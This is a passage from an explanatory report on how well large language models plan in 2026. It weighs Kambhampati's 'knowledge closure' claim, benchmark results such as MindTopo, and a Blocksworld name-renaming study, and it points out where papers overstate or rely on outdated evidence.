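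Kambhampati has also made a broader claim that now looks doubtful. PPC Land's *large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue* quotes an April 2025 post in which he wrote that neither kind of model can go beyond "humanity's knowledge closure", as he thinks true discoveries require. AI models disproved conjectures in 2026, which contradicts his claim if the closure means what people have already worked out. The closure could instead mean everything that follows logically from what people know. Those results would then be consistent with his claim, but most new mathematics by people would not count as true discovery either.

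### Tests from the second half of 2026

Planning researchers still disagree about how far the models have come. In March 2026 Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, including the two who wrote the July 2025 comparison, called it an open question whether language models can be viable planners. The announcement for the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, held in June 2026 at ICAPS, the field's main conference, describes planning as "one of the last bastions that remain standing".

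Later tests suggest that planning skill is uneven. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, the July 2026 study that found evidence of two planning abilities, larger models and longer reasoning helped with judging whether an action is allowed and what it will change. They did little for questions about whether a situation can ever be reached, or about landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search, so the models are weak at something classical planners do well. The study tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the largest models share the weakness.

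*MindTopo* (September 2026) covers newer models. It tests reasoning and planning about topology, the properties of shapes that stay the same when they stretch or bend, such as how their parts are connected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.5% on the reasoning tasks and 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy planning problems, it scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%.

The study's summary that every model plans less well than it reasons is true of the overall averages, but on the easy problems both Astra and people did better at planning than at reasoning. On another set of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning average was only 22% of its reasoning average, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was over 80%. Gemini had solved more formally described tasks than the best classical planner but was comparatively poor at this different kind of planning, so success on such tasks does not guarantee success elsewhere.

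*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) repeated the renaming test in a more controlled way, replacing a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the usual names and 16 when all the names had changed. Because the problems were otherwise the same, the names clearly caused the drop, but 40 problems are too few to measure its size precisely.

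The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models. Yet the paper opens with the general claim that language models "perform poorly on classical planning". In support, it cites PlanBench's 2023 paper for the statement that "frontier models" solve fewer than 3% of standard problems. By October 2026 that figure was more than three years old, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 68% of a much harder set.
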